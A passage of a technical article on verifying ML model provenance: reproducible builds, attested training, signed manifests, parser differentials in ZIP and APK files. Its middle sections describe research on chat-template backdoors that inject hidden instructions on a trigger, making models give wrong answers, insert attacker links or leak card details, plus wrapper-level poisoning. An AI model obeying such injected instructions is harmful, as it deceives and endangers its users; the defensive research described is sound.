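A matching rebuild is good evidence that the distributed file came from the stated source. An attacker who broke into Debian's build server would also have to break into every independent rebuilder or compromise something they share, such as the compiler specified in the `.buildinfo` file. If that compiler inserted malicious code, every rebuild would contain it and the digests would match. The number of rebuilders also matters, and Levsen asked his audience to set up their own so that users wouldn't have to rely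 on his.

The source itself may be malicious. In 2024, developers found a backdoor in xz-utils, a compression package used throughout Linux. McCann cites it as a case where signatures gave no protection, because the attack relied on socially engineering the person who held the signing key. Rebuilding the package would not have revealed the backdoor either, because the malicious code was in the source archive that distributions built from.

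A failed match, on the other hand, is weak evidence of an attack, since a stray timestamp is enough to cause one.

This applies directly to the parser P and the runtime R, which are ordinary programs. Someone could use a reproducible build to check that a copy of llama.cpp came from its public source code, whatever model it later loads. Checking the model's bytes b in the same way means repeating the training.

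### Why training is harder to repeat

Training is also a kind of build. A training program T takes data D and settings k, including the random seed (the number from which the program generates its random choices). It runs in an environment e′ and produces a model file:

b = T(D, k, e′)

Re-derivation means running T again on the declared inputs and comparing the new file with b. Repeating a conversion such as quantization is much easier than repeating the training run, because it starts from weights that the publisher has released. The first difficulty in repeating the training run is D.

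Repeating a training run requires the original data, which few publishers of large models release in full. Some of it may be private or under someone else's copyright, and developers treat their selection as a trade secret. A list of sources isn't enough to repeat the run, because web pages change and disappear. The examples must also be in the same order, because each one changes the weights used to process the next.

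*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that publishers record the identifier, version or digest, and sampling policy of each dataset, but record some other inputs, such as random seeds and driver versions, only as hashes. A hash lets someone who already has the value confirm it, but someone trying to repeat the run can't recover a long configuration file from its hash. A short value is easier to recover, since anyone could find a seed of 42 by hashing small numbers until one matched.

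A volunteer can rebuild a Debian package on an ordinary computer, but few organizations could afford to retrain a model with 8.2 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens just to check a file. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 4.9 × 10²³ operations for this model. If each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, the run takes about 14,000 GPU-days, or two weeks on 1,000 GPUs. These figures exclude failed attempts and experiments.

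Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its terms, and GPUs often add partial sums in whatever order the processing units finish. Two training runs on the same machine can therefore produce weights that differ in the last digit after one step. The next step starts from these different weights, so the discrepancy can grow.

A single weight w is enough to show how. At each step, training subtracts the gradient g (the slope of the error) times a learning rate η:

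w ← w − ηg

Suppose that in a second run the weight differs by a tiny amount δ. If the error curve has curvature λ at that point, the gradients differ by about λδ. After one step, the difference is

δ′ = δ − ηλδ = (1 − ηλ)δ

With a small learning rate, the difference shrinks where the curve bends upward (λ is positive) and grows where it bends downward (λ is negative). With η = 0.01 and λ = −0.1, each step multiplies the difference by 1.001. A difference of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, the gap between neighboring 32-bit numbers just above 1, would reach 1 after about 16,000 steps. The curvature in a real model keeps changing and the formula holds only for small differences, but large runs have many thousands of steps in which to diverge.

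A byte comparison is even stricter, because a single differing bit in the final file causes a mismatch. Even where the curve shrinks old differences, every training step can introduce new ones.

Frameworks offer settings that force sums into a fixed order, though they usually slow training down. With these settings, the same data order and seed, and identical software and chips, a small run can produce the same bytes twice. A different type of chip or a newer version of a mathematical library can still group the sums differently, even with these settings. The number of GPUs also matters, because each one handles part of the data and the program then adds their gradients together. If a machine fails partway through and the run continues on fewer machines, anyone repeating it needs to know when that happened.

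A record like Debian's `.buildinfo` could hold all of these details. A software rebuilder can download an old compiler from an archive, but repeating a training run after several years might require thousands of GPUs that nobody sells anymore.

### Checking part of a run

A verifier can sometimes catch a false claim by repeating only part of the training. Suppose the publisher divides the run into 1,000 segments and saves the complete training state at the end of each. It publishes the digests of these checkpoints before it knows which segments the verifier will choose. The verifier then picks 20 segments at random, reruns each from the preceding checkpoint and checks whether it leads to the next one.

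For the model in the cost example, the check would take about 280 GPU-days instead of 14,000. Its chance of detecting fraud depends on how much of the run the publisher falsified. If 100 of the segments are false, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, but if only one is false, the chance is 2%. A backdoor that needs only a short burst of training on poisoned data would therefore probably go undetected.

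Storing the checkpoints also takes a lot of space. Many training methods keep two extra numbers for each weight, so a checkpoint with 32-bit numbers would be about 98 GB, and 1,000 of them would be about 98 TB. The verifier also needs the data for the selected segments.

Differences in arithmetic also remain a problem, although they have less time to grow over a short segment. A verifier with different hardware would have to accept results that are close but not identical. A dishonest publisher could then push the weights in a chosen direction by less than the permitted amount in every segment.

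A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof lets someone check that a program ran correctly on certain inputs without rerunning it or seeing the inputs. This would suit publishers who want to keep their data private. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to fine-tuning and links them to records of the data's origin. It argues that the regular structure of language models makes the proofs practical to combine. But a proof about the computation can't establish that the publisher described the data accurately, which according to the paper still requires an audit. The paper also treats protected hardware as a complement where proofs are incomplete or require too much computation.

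### Training on hardware that signs a record

Attested training lets a verifier check a training run without repeating it. The training takes place inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), protected hardware that can sign a statement of which code was loaded into it. The verifier doesn't need the data, a second cluster or arithmetic that matches the original run's, but does have to trust the hardware.

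*Atlas*, a system from Intel's research laboratories, applies this to each step in a model's history. As Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025), in *Atlas*, describe it, a program called an attestation client runs alongside the training job:

1. The client hashes every dataset and model that enters the job, and has a verification service compare the digests with reference values in a transparency log.
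2. It checks the TEE's measurements of the machine's hardware, firmware and software before the job starts.
3. The job runs in the TEE, and the client records changes to the weights and settings.
4. The client hashes the outputs and signs the complete record with a key generated inside the TEE.
5. It includes the hash of the record for each input, so that a verifier can follow the chain from a finished model back to the preparation of its data.

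The prototype writes its records in a format from C2PA, a standard first used by photographers and news organizations to show where an image came from. It stores them in a modified version of Sigstore's log.

*Atlas* is meant to work even if the cloud provider, the model hub or the model's producer is dishonest. The verifier must trust the hardware, the operators of the log, and the organizations that manage the participants' keys. *Atlas* does not cover physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing. Excluding physical attacks is a considerable limitation, because a possibly dishonest cloud provider has physical access to the machines.

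The checks also depend on the reference values. If someone poisoned a dataset before its digest was first logged, the poisoned version would become the reference. Every later check would succeed, and the chain would accurately record that the model was trained on it.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested the prototype by fine-tuning BERT, a small language model from 2018, and versions of a search-ranking model based on two 2-billion-parameter models. Training took less than 8% longer in all their tests, though they call the measurements preliminary. An earlier system by Chrapek and colleagues added less than 10% overhead when fine-tuning models such as Llama 2 in Intel's TEEs.

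Neither figure is much evidence about training a large model from scratch. The *Atlas* prototype used TDX, a TEE in Intel's processors, while large training runs do nearly all their arithmetic on GPUs. Spoczynski and colleagues identify attestation for GPUs and other accelerators as a difficulty, and expect newer confidential GPUs to extend the coverage. For convenience, their prototype also put the verification service in the same component as the attestation client, so the tests didn't include a verifier outside the training provider's systems, which the security argument depends on.

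Ordinary software builds may get similar protection. SLSA's *current activities* describes a draft track for build environments, in which the build platform would run on machines that can measure their own state and attest to it.

Tan and colleagues propose a promotion gate, a checkpoint that every model must pass before it enters the receiving organization's training or production systems. The gate reads two sets of claims. Training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and details of the run. The publisher writes them as in-toto attestations, signs them through Sigstore and ties them to the model's digest. Release claims include the file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions the model needs. The gate then admits, blocks or quarantines the model.

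In one example, a team downloads a checkpoint that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and records what is missing. The team could then repackage the model in a safer format or ask for provenance. If the company also has a sandbox, it can load the model there, and the gate would block the model if it made an unexpected network connection.

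| | Atlas, by Spoczynski and colleagues | Promotion gate, by Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What it binds together | the digests of a step's inputs and outputs, and measurements of the machine that ran it | the model's digest and its publisher's claims about training and release |
| Who produces the record | software at the training provider, with a key from the TEE | whoever signs the claims |
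| Whom the verifier must trust | the hardware's maker, the log's operators and the source of the reference values | the signers, the build platform if there is one, and the makers of the scanners |
| Evidence so far | a prototype and two fine-tuning case studies | a design and a plan for testing it |

Tan and colleagues describe the training claims as verifiable because they are cryptographically bound to the model. The binding prevents anyone from moving the claims to a different model or editing them later, but it can't show that they were true when the publisher signed them. A publisher who trained on stolen data could sign a list that omits it, and the gate would still find a valid signature and a matching digest. Detecting the omission would require evidence from a source other than the publisher, such as a TEE or an independent build platform. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that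 static scans can't reliably find subtle backdoors in the weights.

### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a product. Companies use it to check, for example, whether a newly discovered fault affects anything they run. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. An AI bill of materials extends the list to datasets, models and training processes. Tan and colleagues propose putting their release claims into CycloneDX's version for machine learning.

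Some entries are easy to check and others depend entirely on the publisher's word:

| Entry | How a user can check it | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| digest of the weights | hash the file | how the publisher made the weights |
| base model | look for a signature and provenance on that model | whether this model really descends from it |
| training datasets | compare digests, if the data is public | whether the publisher used them, and used nothing else |
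| file format and embedded code | inspect the files | whether the code is safe |
| scan results | run the scanner again | whether the scanner misses something |
| test scores | run the tests again | how the model behaves on other inputs |

Signing the list doesn't make the entries in the last column more certain. McCann points out that SPDX and CycloneDX lists also don't prove which registry, or download site, supplied a component.

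Levsen compares software bills of materials to Debian's `.buildinfo` files, which also list components and versions. Anyone can test a `.buildinfo` file by rebuilding the package from it and comparing the result with Debian's. If the list omits something that affects the result, the rebuild will probably fail or produce different bytes. An AI bill of materials is rarely tested this way, because hardly anyone has the data and computers to repeat the training. A publisher can therefore leave out a dataset without causing a visible mismatch.

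## Settings, templates and code outside the signed files

A model's behavior depends on its settings, tokenizer, chat template and any Python code, as well as its weights. A signature on the weights alone covers none of the others, so a user can have a valid signature and an accurate record of how the publisher trained the weights and still not know how the model will behave.

### From a name to a running model

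With Hugging Face's Transformers library, a user can load a model with one line of Python that gives only its name. The library then goes through roughly these steps:

1. It finds the files, either in a folder on disk or in a repository on the hub. According to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, it uses the branch `main` unless the user asks for another branch, a tag or a particular commit.
2. It looks for an adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model. If the folder contains `adapter_config.json` and the user has installed Hugging Face's adapter library, it loads the base model named in that file, often from another repository.
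3. It reads `config.json` and chooses a configuration class from the `model_type` field. If that field is missing, it looks for a known type in the name of the repository or folder.
4. It finds the code for the architecture. This is normally its own code, but `config.json` can point to Python files instead, which the library runs if the user allows remote code.
5. It picks the weight files, preferring safetensors to PyTorch's older format. If the publisher has split the weights, the index determines which files it opens.
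6. It chooses a number type from `config.json`. If there is none, it uses the type of the first floating-point weight.
7. In a separate call, it loads the tokenizer and the chat template.

The caller can also replace any value in `config.json` by passing an option of the same name.

| What the library uses | Does a signature on the weight files cover it? | Does a signature on the whole folder cover it? |
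|---|---|---|
| weight files | yes | yes |
| index, `config.json`, `generation_config.json` | no | yes |
| tokenizer files and chat template | no | yes |
| Python code in the folder | no | yes |
| Python code in another repository | no | only the reference to it |
| base model that an adapter needs, in another repository | no | only the reference to it |
| revision, caller's options, folder name | no | no |
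| the Transformers library itself | no | no |

A signature on a weight file protects the user only if the library loads that file. Suppose a publisher signs one file in PyTorch's older format, and someone with access to the folder adds a safetensors file containing different weights. The library loads the new file and ignores the signed one, whose signature is still valid. A check of the whole folder would fail because of the extra file, unless the user had set the tool to skip unsigned files. With that option on, an attacker could also add an `adapter_config.json` that directs the library to a different base model.

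Part of a loaded model may not come from any file. Hugging Face explains that loading creates a model with random weights and then replaces them with the saved weights. A checkpoint for generating text has no final layer for sorting text into categories, so if a user loads it as a classifier, that layer keeps its random values and the library prints a warning.

Adapters have settings of their own. The most common kind, LoRA, changes a weight matrix W to

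W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where B and A are two small matrices from the adapter's weight file, and `adapter_config.json` supplies the numbers α and r. The value of r has to match the size of the matrices, but α can be any number. If a publisher released a safety fix as an adapter, someone could set α to 0 and remove the fix without touching a single weight file.

### Pinning a revision

The branch `main` can change, so the same line of Python may load different files next week. Owners can move tags too. A commit identifier is a hash that depends on every file in the repository, so specifying one, known as pinning, fixes the whole set. Pinning still relies on the hub to return the right files for that commit. A signature check removes that reliance, but only for the folder the user checked. Someone who verifies a folder and then loads the model by its repository name may get another copy, so it is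 safer to give the library the folder's path.

The `auto_map` field can name code in another repository, and the revision that the user pinned for the model doesn't apply to that code. Transformers has a separate option for it, `code_revision`, and uses the latest code on the other repository's main branch if the user doesn't set it. A signature on the whole model folder would stay valid even if the owner of the other repository changed the code.

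Remote code can also alter a familiar model. In an example from the programming blog Clay-Atlas (2024), the settings for Mistral-7B keep the standard architecture name, but `auto_map` points the library to a local Python file containing a modified version of the architecture. Because remote code runs on the user's machine, Hugging Face advises users to read it first and to allow it only from repositories they trust. A publisher can make the code easier to check by copying it into the model folder, pointing `auto_map` to the copy and signing the whole folder.

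### One changed setting

A network with four weights is enough to show how a setting can reverse an answer. The network multiplies its input x by 1 and by −1, applies an activation function f to each result, and adds them with weights of 1 and 4:

y = f(x) + 4f(−x)

A program accepts the input if y is positive and rejects it if y is negative. The weight file holds the numbers 1, −1, 1 and 4, and a configuration file names the function. ReLU, a common choice, turns negative numbers into zero. Another, SiLU, computes z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For x = 1, the results are:

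| Setting | f(1) | f(−1) | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `relu` | 1 | 0 | 1 | accept |
| `silu` | 0.731 | −0.269 | −0.345 | reject |

The weight file is the same 16 bytes in both cases, so a signature on it is valid for both. A language model's `config.json` also specifies its activation function. Changing it in a large model would probably produce obvious nonsense. An attacker could make a less conspicuous change to a spam filter, because a classifier's `config.json` lists the label for each output. Swapping "spam" and "legitimate" reverses every answer but leaves all the weights and scores unchanged.

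Editing the chat template changes the model's input but not the model. Suppose a company tells its chatbot to answer only from the product manual, and a customer then asks a question. One template passes both messages to the model, but if another leaves out the company's instruction, the same model may answer from whatever it learned in training.

### Backdoors in chat templates

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase. Attackers usually have to train it into the weights. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, showed that editing the template is enough. They took models in GGUF format and changed only the template in each file. If t is the original template and m is the conversation, the altered template t′ works like this:

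- without the trigger in the user's latest message, t′(m) = t(m)
- with the trigger, t′(m) = an added instruction, followed by t(m)

The user never sees the added instruction, and the model treats it as coming from the operator. Ordinary tests won't reveal the backdoor, because without the trigger the original and altered templates produce the same text.

Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared the clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger, using 500 factual questions per combination. With the clean template and no trigger, the models answered 89.6% of the questions correctly. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed this by 1.7 percentage points on average. Together they reduced it to 14.8%, because the added instruction was to give plausible wrong answers. The Qwen models were the most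 accurate in this condition, at 25.3%, while the largest Llama model fell to 0.2%.

In another test, the added instruction was to include an attacker's web address in answers. The models did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. The paper's abstract gives success rates above 80%, which leaves out the encoded version. None of the models produced the address in the other three conditions.

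Changing the runtime didn't help. Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on three models in llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and the results differed from those in llama.cpp by under 5% on average. All four programs apply the template before the model starts computing, so the model receives the same altered input in each.

The attack also worked on agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. In a demonstration on a mock shopping site, an agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four runs with the trigger and in none of the three without it. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. The lower figure doesn't mean that Qwen3-8B recognized the attack, because it often focused on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning.

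Fogel and colleagues claim that the backdoor bypassed every defense they tested. In a second set of agent tasks, one defense reduced the backdoor's success rate with Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could then no longer complete any legitimate tasks. The defenses look for malicious instructions in the user's messages or in material the agent reads, whereas the backdoor's instructions come from the template.

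The template in *BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds an instruction to every prompt to give a certain answer if the input contains the trigger. This makes the instruction easier to discover, and the method works only if the model detects the trigger and follows the instruction.

Their results were accordingly less consistent. They tested six open models on five text-classification tasks, using either a word or a sentence as the trigger. With the sentence, Llama-3.1-70B gave the attacker's chosen answer for every film review and every news item. Mistral-Small did so for only 5.66% of product reviews, although 16.67% of the test reviews actually belonged in the chosen category. On some tasks the backdoor also noticeably reduced accuracy on text that didn't contain the trigger. With a word-triggered backdoor, Mistral-Small's accuracy at recognizing spam in such text fell from 77%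 to 52%.

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 91% to 100% for three further models, including GPT-4o-mini. They used these models through online services and couldn't change their templates, so they put the instruction in the system prompt (the operator's opening message) instead. The high rates show how well these models follow instructions. An outsider would still have no way to replace the template on the provider's servers.

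### Finding an altered template

Both groups found that Hugging Face's security scans missed their templates. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered models and published the scan results for one, which showed no warnings. The scanners look for malware and unsafe file formats, but a template is plain text that uses only ordinary features of its language. For the same reason, restricting what a template can do to the computer doesn't help. Before publication, Fogel and colleagues reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes a program for running local models. Neither company had committed to a fix when the paper was written.

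Asking a language model to review the template also worked poorly. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 40 altered templates, five times each, and it called the template malicious in 15 of the 200 answers. It never flagged a clean template. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model with better instructions might catch more.

Comparing the template with the developer's original is more reliable, because any added lines stand out. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this. They also propose that hubs scan for templates that search the user's words for a specific phrase and then add instructions, though an attacker could disguise this pattern. There are fairly few templates to review. In April 2026, the more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face contained only 3,130 distinct templates. A hub could have people read the common ones and publish a list of approved digests.

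Checking a signature on the developer's own GGUF file would also reveal a changed template, since the template is inside the signed file. But developers often don't publish a GGUF file. They usually release full-precision weights, and volunteers make the smaller GGUF versions that many people run. An attacker can pose as one of these volunteers and sign an altered file with a valid identity.

### Changes made after the model has answered

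An application usually has a wrapper, code that builds the prompt and formats the model's answer. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, hid a backdoor in the combination of a wrapper and its settings file. The wrapper changes the finished answer only if two conditions hold:

- a hidden marker in the wrapper matches a value in the settings file, which the attacker computed with a secret key
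- the hash of the wrapper itself, ignoring comments and differences in spacing, matches another value in that file

Someone who reads only the settings file finds two hashes but no readable condition. The wrapper made the right decision every time with 15 language and vision-language models. Its effect, a harmless banner added to the answer, was visible in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

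Arif and colleagues then considered a deployment whose signature covered the weights or software packages but not the wrapper and its settings. The banner still appeared in 73% to 82% of cases. They attribute rates below 100% to how the answers were formatted and filtered, but it is hard to see why signing other files would lower the rate. The signature doesn't stop the wrapper from running, so the lower figures shouldn't count as partial protection.

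Arif and colleagues argue that the attack is impossible "by construction" if the publisher signs the entire release and the user checks it when the model runs. They give no experimental result for this claim, but the argument is sound for changes made after signing. Signing doesn't protect a user who accepts any signer, because the malicious developer in the paper's scenario, who uploads a complete altered bundle, could also sign it.

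The attack also needs its secret key on the machine that runs the wrapper. An outsider who can only publish files would need another way to put the key there. Template backdoors don't need such a key, so they are the more practical threat.

### Legitimate edits and a second signature

Operators, the organizations that run models for their users, have good reasons to change templates and settings. Fogel and colleagues mention adding a company's own instructions, adjusting the markers for each speaker and building in safety rules. In one of their tests, a safety-oriented template and system prompt together raised the refusal rate for malicious requests by 12.5% on average, and the models still answered all harmless questions. Some edits only fix a fault, such as renaming a variable to make a Kimi K3 template work in llama.cpp.

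Any of these edits invalidates a signature on the whole folder, and the verification tool can't distinguish the edit from an attack. Fogel and colleagues consider comparing templates with the developer's original impractical on a large scale because it causes the same kind of false alarm. An operator whose check fails after every routine edit will be tempted to exclude the template from the check, which would also let an attacker's edit to the template pass.

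The operator can avoid this by adding a second signature. It first verifies the publisher's signature on the original folder, then makes and reviews its edits, and finally signs a new manifest under its own identity. For a model with an edited template, the two manifests might look like this (the digests are invented):

| File | Publisher's manifest | Operator's manifest |
|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | c9d2…5b | c9d2…5b |
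| `config.json` | a41f…07 | a41f…07 |
| `tokenizer.json` | 3e88…f1 | 3e88…f1 |
| `chat_template.jinja` | 77b0…2c | e5f4…90 |

The operator's servers accept only a folder that matches the operator's manifest, so they would reject a template altered after the review. Before deployment, a separate check confirms that every file except the template still has the publisher's digest. This would detect whether an employee had replaced the weights while editing the template. If the template later turns out to be harmful, the manifests show that the operator introduced it.

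The standard signing tool would reject the edited folder if the operator checked it against the publisher's signature. Leaving the publisher's folder unchanged and keeping the edits in a second folder is simpler than writing a script to compare the manifests. vLLM, for example, accepts a separate template file when it starts. The second folder can also hold the launch options, a copy of any code from other repositories and the required version of each library. The operator then signs the second folder, and that signature covers inputs the publisher could not have known about.

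Arif and colleagues propose a runtime filter to enforce the operator's choices. It hashes the wrapper and compares the hash with a trusted value, for instance from a signed manifest or an operator's list of approved files. If the values differ, the application returns a neutral output. The filter added less than 0.5% to the response time and stopped their attack when the trusted value came from the clean wrapper. It doesn't protect against a malicious wrapper that the operator has approved, so somebody still has to read the code before signing.

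The filter ignores comments and leading spaces so that harmless reformatting doesn't change the hash. This is risky if the wrapper is in Python, where leading spaces determine which lines belong to a condition. An attacker could move a line out of an "if" block, so that it always runs, without changing the hash. Hashing the exact bytes prevents this, and an operator who reformats the file can sign it again.

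## Why two programs can read the same file differently

Matching file hashes show that everyone has the same bytes b, but their programs may still get different models from them. Security researchers call it a parser differential when two programs read different content from the same bytes. In symbols, P₁(b, s) ≠ P₂(b, s), where P₁ and P₂ are the parsers and s is the settings they share. For example, the value of the four bytes 00 00 80 3F depends on the number type a parser assumes. Each program may work as its developers intended, so testing them separately may not reveal the problem.

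### Causes of disagreement

Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, traced 18 examples to their causes. They chose cases with enough public information to establish the cause, so the survey doesn't show how common each one is. Five causes are especially relevant to model files:

| Cause | Input | One program's reading | Another program's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| vague specification | an email address with an underscore in the host name | valid | invalid |
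| tolerance of malformed input | `<!--->` in an XML file | the start of a comment | a complete, empty comment |
| duplicate entries | `foo=1&foo=123` in a web address | 1 | 123 |
| one fact in two places | a web request of type POST with a header that says PUT | POST | PUT |
| different integer limits | 4,294,967,299 | 4,294,967,299 | 3 |

Email software developers have to follow three specifications, for email, domain names and host names. Domain names may contain underscores but host names may not, and developers disagree about which rule applies to an email address.

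The XML comment `<!--->` is malformed, and both parsers should have rejected it. One skips the whole opening, `<!--`, before it looks for the closing `-->`. The other counts the second hyphen as part of both the opening and the closing, so it ends the comment immediately. In 2020, the security researcher Siguza showed that this difference was dangerous in Apple's iOS, which lists an app's permissions in XML, because one parser could skip part of the list as a comment while another read it.

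Programs can read even a valid file differently if it contains duplicate entries. For the web address in the table, Go's standard library returns the first value and Django, a Python web framework, returns the last, as their documentation describes. The same problem can occur in JSON, the format of `config.json`, because its specification recommends unique names but doesn't require them or say which copy to use.

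The contradictory web request got past a filter at GitLab, which makes software for hosting code. A program in front of GitLab's main server rewrote every PUT request before passing it on. This program read the request type from the first line, but the main server read it from the extra header. An attacker could therefore put POST in the first line and PUT in the header, and the request would reach the main server unchanged.

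Integer limits caused programs to read the same website certificate differently. In these certificates, the code 2.5.4.3 introduces the site's name. A parser that keeps only the lowest 32 bits of each number would read 2.5.4.4294967299 as the same code, because 4,294,967,299 is 2³² + 3. An attacker could use this to add a name that only some programs recognize.

Ali and Smith consider earlier researchers' view of parser differentials too narrow. Those researchers assumed that both parsers accept the same valid input but build different structures from it. But the XML comment wasn't valid, and GitLab's two programs could have split the request into identical parts and differed only in which part they acted on.

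### The layout of a ZIP archive

Many file formats are ZIP archives under another name, including Android apps, Python packages, and the model files that PyTorch and Keras usually save. A ZIP archive stores each file's name twice, in a local header just before the file's contents and in a central directory near the end of the archive. The central directory also gives the position of each local header, and an end record after it gives the position of the central directory. Programs traditionally start at the back, according to heise online's *Archive abysses*. They find the end record, use it to locate the central directory, and use the directory to locate each file.

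The Python Package Index (PyPI) is the main public site for Python packages. Its *Preventing ZIP parser confusion attacks on Python package installers* (2025) explains that the ZIP format dates from 1989, when a large archive might span several disks. Users could replace or delete a file by adding new records to the end of the archive instead of rewriting it all. An archive can therefore contain old entries that its directory no longer lists.

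This archive has two copies of one file (the positions are invented):

```
byte 0     local header: config.json    contents: version A
byte 200   local header: config.json    contents: version B
byte 400   central directory: config.json is at byte 0
byte 460   end record: the central directory is at byte 400
```

A program that starts with the directory extracts version A. A program that reads from the front also extracts A, but then reaches a second file with the same name. If it overwrites existing files, it ends up with B. The archive has the same digest in both cases.

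uv, a popular installer for Python packages, used to read archives from the front. This lets a program start unpacking before the download finishes, but it means working without the directory. A security advisory, GitHub's *uv allows ZIP payload obfuscation through parsing differentials* (2025), warned that an attacker could make a package that gave legitimate contents to some installers and malicious contents to others. The attacker could even choose which installer to target. File names were a further problem. According to an advisory from GitLab, Python's own ZIP module cuts a name off at the first zero byte, while uv skipped any file with a zero byte in its name.

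### Tests of 50 ZIP readers

*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how widespread such disagreements are using differential testing, which means giving the same input to several programs and comparing the results. Its tool generates unusual archives and gives each one to 50 ZIP readers in 19 programming languages. The study identified 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them new. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) applies differential testing to pickle, Python's format for saving objects.

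Next, You and colleagues built sample archives for every type and tested each pair of readers. Of the 1,225 pairs, 1,221 disagreed on at least one type. The page for their code, *ZipDiff*, displays the conference's "Results Reproduced" badge.

The researchers designed these archives to cause disagreement, so the figure doesn't mean that readers often disagree about ordinary ZIP files. PyPI checked the 15,000 most downloaded Python packages, of which 13,468 use a ZIP-based format. Only eight had a problem. Four had a file missing from the package's list of contents, two had a list that didn't match the ZIP headers, and two contained duplicate names.

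But an attacker needs only one archive that works. You et al. used ambiguous archives to get past email filters and to falsify the content of office documents. They also altered signed Java archives nested inside a larger one, and Spring Boot, a framework for Java programs, still accepted the signatures. According to GitLab's *Signature forgery in Spring Boot's Loader*, the flaw may affect applications that have their own code for verifying nested archives.

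PyPI now rejects an uploaded ZIP archive if it has any of these faults:

- invalid records or framing information
- duplicate names in the local headers or the central directory
- local headers and a central directory that list different files
- more than one end record, or extra data at the end
- a wrong value in the field that locates the end record

A Python package also contains a `RECORD` file, which lists the other files and can include their digests, much like a manifest. The standard requires installers to reject a package that doesn't match this list, but most never check. PyPI announced that it would reject mismatched uploads from February 2026. It had no evidence that anyone had used its site for such an attack.

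These checks protect PyPI users, whichever installer they use. Other package sites may not have them, so Astral, uv's developer, advises users of those sites to look for ambiguous archives themselves. The checks can also miss ambiguous archives if the program that performs them has a flaw. PyPI recommends Python's ZIP module as a model for other developers, but a white paper from Alpha-Omega (2025), which funds open-source security work, describes a flaw in that module too. The module didn't check the recorded position of one of the end records.

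Testing can find disagreements but can't rule them out. Ali and Smith discuss a possible way to prove agreement for formats that a context-free grammar (a set of rules for building text from smaller pieces) can describe. No general method can decide whether two such grammars accept the same texts, but one can decide the stricter question of whether they also divide every text in the same way. It adds brackets around each piece and compares the bracketed texts. For example, two grammars might both accept 8 − 3 − 2, with one dividing it as [[8 − 3] − 2], which equals 3, and the other as [8 − [3 − 2]], which equals 7.

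But few real parsers follow such a tidy grammar. Ali and Smith found one that used a text-search command to look for a keyword in its input.

### Signed Android apps

Android's original signing method requires a verifier to parse an app before it can check the signature. An Android app is a ZIP archive called an APK. Android's *APK signature scheme v2* explains that an APK signed this way contains a manifest with the digest of each file's uncompressed contents. The verifier has to find and unpack each file to check its digest. A separate program, the installer, then opens the archive again to extract the files.

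In 2013, researchers revealed the "Master Key" flaw in Android. *Leaving our ZIP undone* (Panakkal, 2015) mentions it as one of several serious Android flaws that year. It let an attacker put two files named `classes.dex`, the file that holds an app's code, into one archive. In Ali and Smith's analysis, the verifier stored the entries in a table where a later entry replaced an earlier one with the same name. The installer used a different kind of table that returned the first entry. The attacker put the malicious code first and the original code second, so Android checked the original code, whose digest matched, but installed the malicious code.

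A related flaw required no duplicates. Each local header records the length of an optional extra field, which comes between the file's name and its contents. The installer read the length bytes FD FF as 65,533, but the verifier read them as a signed number, −3. The installer therefore skipped 65,533 bytes to reach the contents, while the verifier went back three bytes into the name. In `classes.dex`, those bytes are "dex", the same three letters that begin an Android code file. An attacker could put the rest of the original code in the extra field, where the verifier would read it, and malicious code after the field, where the installer would read it.

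In 2017, the mobile security company Guardsquare found a file that was valid in two formats at once. Its *Janus Vulnerability CVE -2017-13156 in Android* (2017) explains that a ZIP archive may have extra bytes before its first entry, which the original signing method ignored. A DEX file, such as `classes.dex`, may have extra bytes at its end. An attacker could therefore put a malicious DEX file in front of a signed app. The verifier treated the result as a ZIP archive and found a valid signature, but the program that ran the code identified it as DEX from its first few bytes and ran the malicious code.

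Android would install the combined file as an update to the genuine app, with the same permissions. Guardsquare hadn't seen any attacks, but the security company Trend Micro found at least one app that used the technique to make itself harder for security software to detect.

Android 7.0 had already introduced a signing method that covers the whole file. According to Android's documentation, the verifier treats the APK as a single block of data, so any change outside the signature block, even to the ZIP headers, invalidates the signature. This protected apps signed with the new method against Janus, but only on phones that supported it.

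The new signature is inside the APK, so the verifier still has to do a little parsing. It finds the end record, uses it to locate the central directory and looks for the signature just before the directory. It also requires the end record to come immediately after the directory and to be the last thing in the file. An OMS verifier can skip this search because the signature is in a separate file.

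### Two XML parsers in one signature check

Two parsers can also disagree within a single signature check, as happened in ruby-saml. This library lets people log in to a website through another organization, such as their employer. The organization sends an XML message containing an assertion, which names the user. GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* explains that the signature covers the assertion only indirectly, by covering a block in the message that contains the assertion's digest. The website therefore has to check the assertion against the digest and the block against the signature.

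ruby-saml used two XML parsers, REXML and Nokogiri, for these checks. In late 2024, researchers found ways to write a message so that the two parsers extracted different signature blocks. An attacker could then combine genuine and forged parts:

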